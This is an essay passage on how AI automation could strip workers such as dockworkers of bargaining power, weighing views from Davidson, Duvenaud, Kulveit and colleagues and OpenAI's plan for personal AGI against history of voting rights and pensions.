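If AI replaced a port's whole organization, as at the top of OpenAI's five-level scale, it would unload the ships, decide which ones to unload and deal with the customs office. Nobody at the port could strike, refuse an order or tell a reporter about it. Former dockworkers could block the road, but the police could clear it, and AI might do much of the police's work too. Obedient AI would weaken the protesters' position because it would keep unloading the ships. A developer could build AI that refuses some orders, but the developer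 or a legislator would choose which ones, and the dockworkers would have no more say than before.

AI could meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter by doing most of the tasks in every job, but dockworkers might still be able to close a port easily by striking. Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker would take this power away from office staff but not from dockworkers. Amodei's "country of geniuses" could replace whole organizations of desk workers and, with enough robots, a port's workforce too.

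Most companies now seem to be between replacing tasks and replacing jobs. An MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). Supervisors can still stop the work, though there may be fewer of them.

If workers lose bargaining power before they lose jobs, unions have reason to negotiate over AI early. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* calls for giving workers more power to counterbalance employers who adopt AI. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, from July 2026, says that displacement will make workers harder to organize.

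### Votes without wages

One reply is that a citizen's vote counts the same with or without a job. The history of voting rights partly supports this reply, but it also supports Kulveit and colleagues. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites research showing that European governments between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when revolution seemed more likely. People got the vote partly because rulers feared them. Rulers can break promises made under threat once the danger has passed, but writing those promises into voting rights and constitutional law makes them harder to break.

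Such arrangements are harder to undo, but it can still happen, as it did in Germany and Italy between the wars. *Crisis without Collapse* warns that they last only as long as people keep defending them politically. Its example of Bismarck also shows that people can gain income without gaining influence. In the 1880s he gave German workers social insurance while banning the party he was competing with for their support.

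Retired people are the best current example of influence without wages. Americans over 65 made up 29% of the electorate in 2024 and get generous public benefits. Harvard Gazette's *Why we need to break the grip of ‘oldigarchy’* (2026) suggests that if voters and the wealthy are old, the age of the politicians may not matter. But retired people built up their savings and pension rights while they worked. The younger workers who now pay for those pensions hope to collect pensions themselves, and the government still needs those workers. Retired people show that a large group can keep its power without working, as long as others in their society still work.

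Voting also gives people influence only if it changes what governments do. Duvenaud expects politicians to keep promising human oversight while competition with other countries leaves them unable to deliver it. He notes that nobody held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. He also expects governments to restrict protest once 30% or 40% of people have the free time to block roads all day. Wiblin notes a tension here, since people who can bring down a state still have power. Duvenaud replies that their power to disrupt would provoke the crackdown, and that a government that no longer needs people to get to work has less reason to let them move about freely.

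Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi that elections could stop mattering even without a coup. Checks and balances evolved over centuries to restrain people working at human speed, and a small group with a vast AI workforce might get around them.

### Ownership and law

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the strongest reply to the worry that people would lose economic influence. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to citizens. Davidson sees no reason why competition would make people let AI own property, since an owner can let AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profit.

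Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence this way, but thinks a few people would probably gain it. He guesses that everyone losing power, even though AI reliably does what people want, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want. He can't see why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost control themselves, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them.

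This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose influence, but workers such as dockworkers could still lose theirs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains why influence would become concentrated by default. Everyone has one brain and can't accumulate more, so the ability to work is widely spread, while ownership of capital is concentrated and ownership of AI even more so.

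The reply also assumes that owners keep real control of what they own. Duvenaud compares future owners with English kings, who once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. The comparison is imperfect because not all of that decline was gradual. Charles I lost his power in a civil war and was then executed. Duvenaud admits that he has no decisive argument against the possibility that people could collect a small share of the machines' income forever. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people received 2% of it, they would have twice today's total income but little say over the other 98%.

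*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity called an "algorithmic corporation," which AI would run and people would own, with the owners' names on record. Displaced dockworkers would then know whom to sue, but they still couldn't strike, because AI would be doing their work.

Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. Mass unemployment might itself interrupt that progress, if angry voters acted soon enough. But people may need their bargaining power to force a response, and they may have lost much of it by the time the problem is obvious. Researchers who spoke to CBS News in October 2026 said the time to prepare is now.

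### Personal AI and OpenAI's warning

Drago and Laine think laws and institutions won't be stable on their own once governments stop needing people. They want developers to align AI with individual users and to spread control of it widely, so ordinary people can still earn money and compete with established companies.

OpenAI's plan of June 2026 partly overlaps with this. In it, Altman and Pachocki call automating everything "dangerous" without explaining why. The closest they come to a reason is their next sentence, which says that AI should help people pursue their goals, "not become untethered from them". Elsewhere they write that concentrated power makes societies fragile, and that a future with widely distributed power would be safer. Their proposals include giving everyone a personal AGI and a meaningful share of the prosperity AI creates. They do not discuss the power that people have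 because others need their work.

Personal AI would spread power only if it worked for its user rather than for the company that supplies it, and if users had enough computing to compete. A dockworker with one AI assistant would be no match for a port company with a million copies of the same model. The assistant could still explain the law, organize a campaign and help the dockworker start a business. But if the port can run without dockworkers, even an assistant that negotiates very well has little to bargain with, and dockworkers would have to get their influence from votes, property or customers of their own.
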